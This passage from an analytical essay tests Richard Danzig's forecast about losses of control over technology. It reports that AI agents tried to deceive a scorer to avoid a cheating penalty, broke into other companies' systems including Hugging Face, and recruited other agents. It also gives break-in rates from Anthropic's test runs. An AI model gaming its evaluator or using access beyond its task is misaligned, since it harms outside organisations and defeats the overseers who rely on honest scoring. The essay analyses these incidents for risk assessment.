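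Danzig also did not foresee how the systems failed. None of his four properties suggests that a system will keep looking for a way around whatever stops it. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to overcome an obstacle to their goal, and they recruited others as they went.

In the 2018 interview, Danzig told Breaking Defense that "error is as important as malevolence". The article treats a hostile AI as an extreme case and simple error as far more likely. The attack on Hugging Face falls between malevolence and error. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and still joined it.

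The incident also complicates the claim that deterrence has no effect on harm without hostile intent. The agents expected the scorer to disqualify them for cheating, and they responded by breaking into another company's systems to find out how to avoid the penalty. Danzig's practical conclusion still holds, because the threat did not prevent the harm. But his reason for it was that inadvertent harm involves no decision that a threat could influence, and these agents did make decisions.

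Danzig should not be blamed too much for this. Even one of the investigators, a specialist writing in 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, said that the attack surprised her. But AI-safety researchers had described the basic problem before Danzig published. OpenAI's agents tried to deceive a scorer for much the same reason that the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* disables its own vision. He could have found the mechanism in that literature, though probably not the scale.

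### Could the forecast have failed?

Complicated technologies have always had accidents, so a forecast that more will happen, in some field, at some time and from any of three broad causes, could hardly be wrong. The forecast also has no deadline, so a decade without accidents would not disprove it.

Suppose, for illustration, that serious losses of control happen independently and at a steady average rate of one every two years. The chance of at least one in eight years is then about 98 percent. If they happen twice as often, it is 99.97 percent. Seeing at least one accident therefore gives almost no help in deciding between the two rates, and someone who thought the danger was stable would have expected one about as confidently as Danzig did.

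The number of accidents is more informative. Eight accidents in eight years would be about 4.7 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. But this comparison requires a consistent count of the same kinds of event throughout the period, and no such count exists for the cases described here.

A list like this is also biased because its cases were chosen for being failures. It leaves out every missile that stayed in its launcher and every update that installed properly. Anthropic's review is unusual because it also reports the total number of test runs. Claude could have reached the internet in 141,006 runs, and six of them led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six were repeats of the same exercise, so there were three separate incidents, or about one per 47,000 runs.

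A rate that low can still produce regular accidents if companies run enough tests. At one in 23,500, a million similar runs would produce about 43 break-ins on average. This supports Danzig's view that people will lose control repeatedly, although the rate would change with the models, exercises and precautions.

The record is also biased because some accidents go undetected. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions, the earliest of which dated from April. Anthropic found them only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. More searching will therefore turn up more incidents, even if the true number stays the same. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two companies' disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern".

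Some parts of the forecast could have been proved wrong. Danzig's prediction of how fast technologies would spread was mostly wrong for nuclear weapons. He also predicted that the American national security establishment would be among those to lose control, and the public evidence for that consists of a sabotaged network program and some drone boats. There is no evidence for the most extreme outcome, a catastrophic loss of control over AI, since Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, put the number of past cases at zero.

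Testing the claim that the risk is growing requires accident rates rather than a longer list of accidents. The US Air Force counts its most serious aviation mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, so it can see whether a type of aircraft is becoming safer. Armed forces could count accidents with autonomous systems in the same way, and AI companies could report break-ins per million test runs. If those rates fell faster than the use of the systems grew, there would be fewer incidents each year, which would be evidence against Danzig's most important claim.
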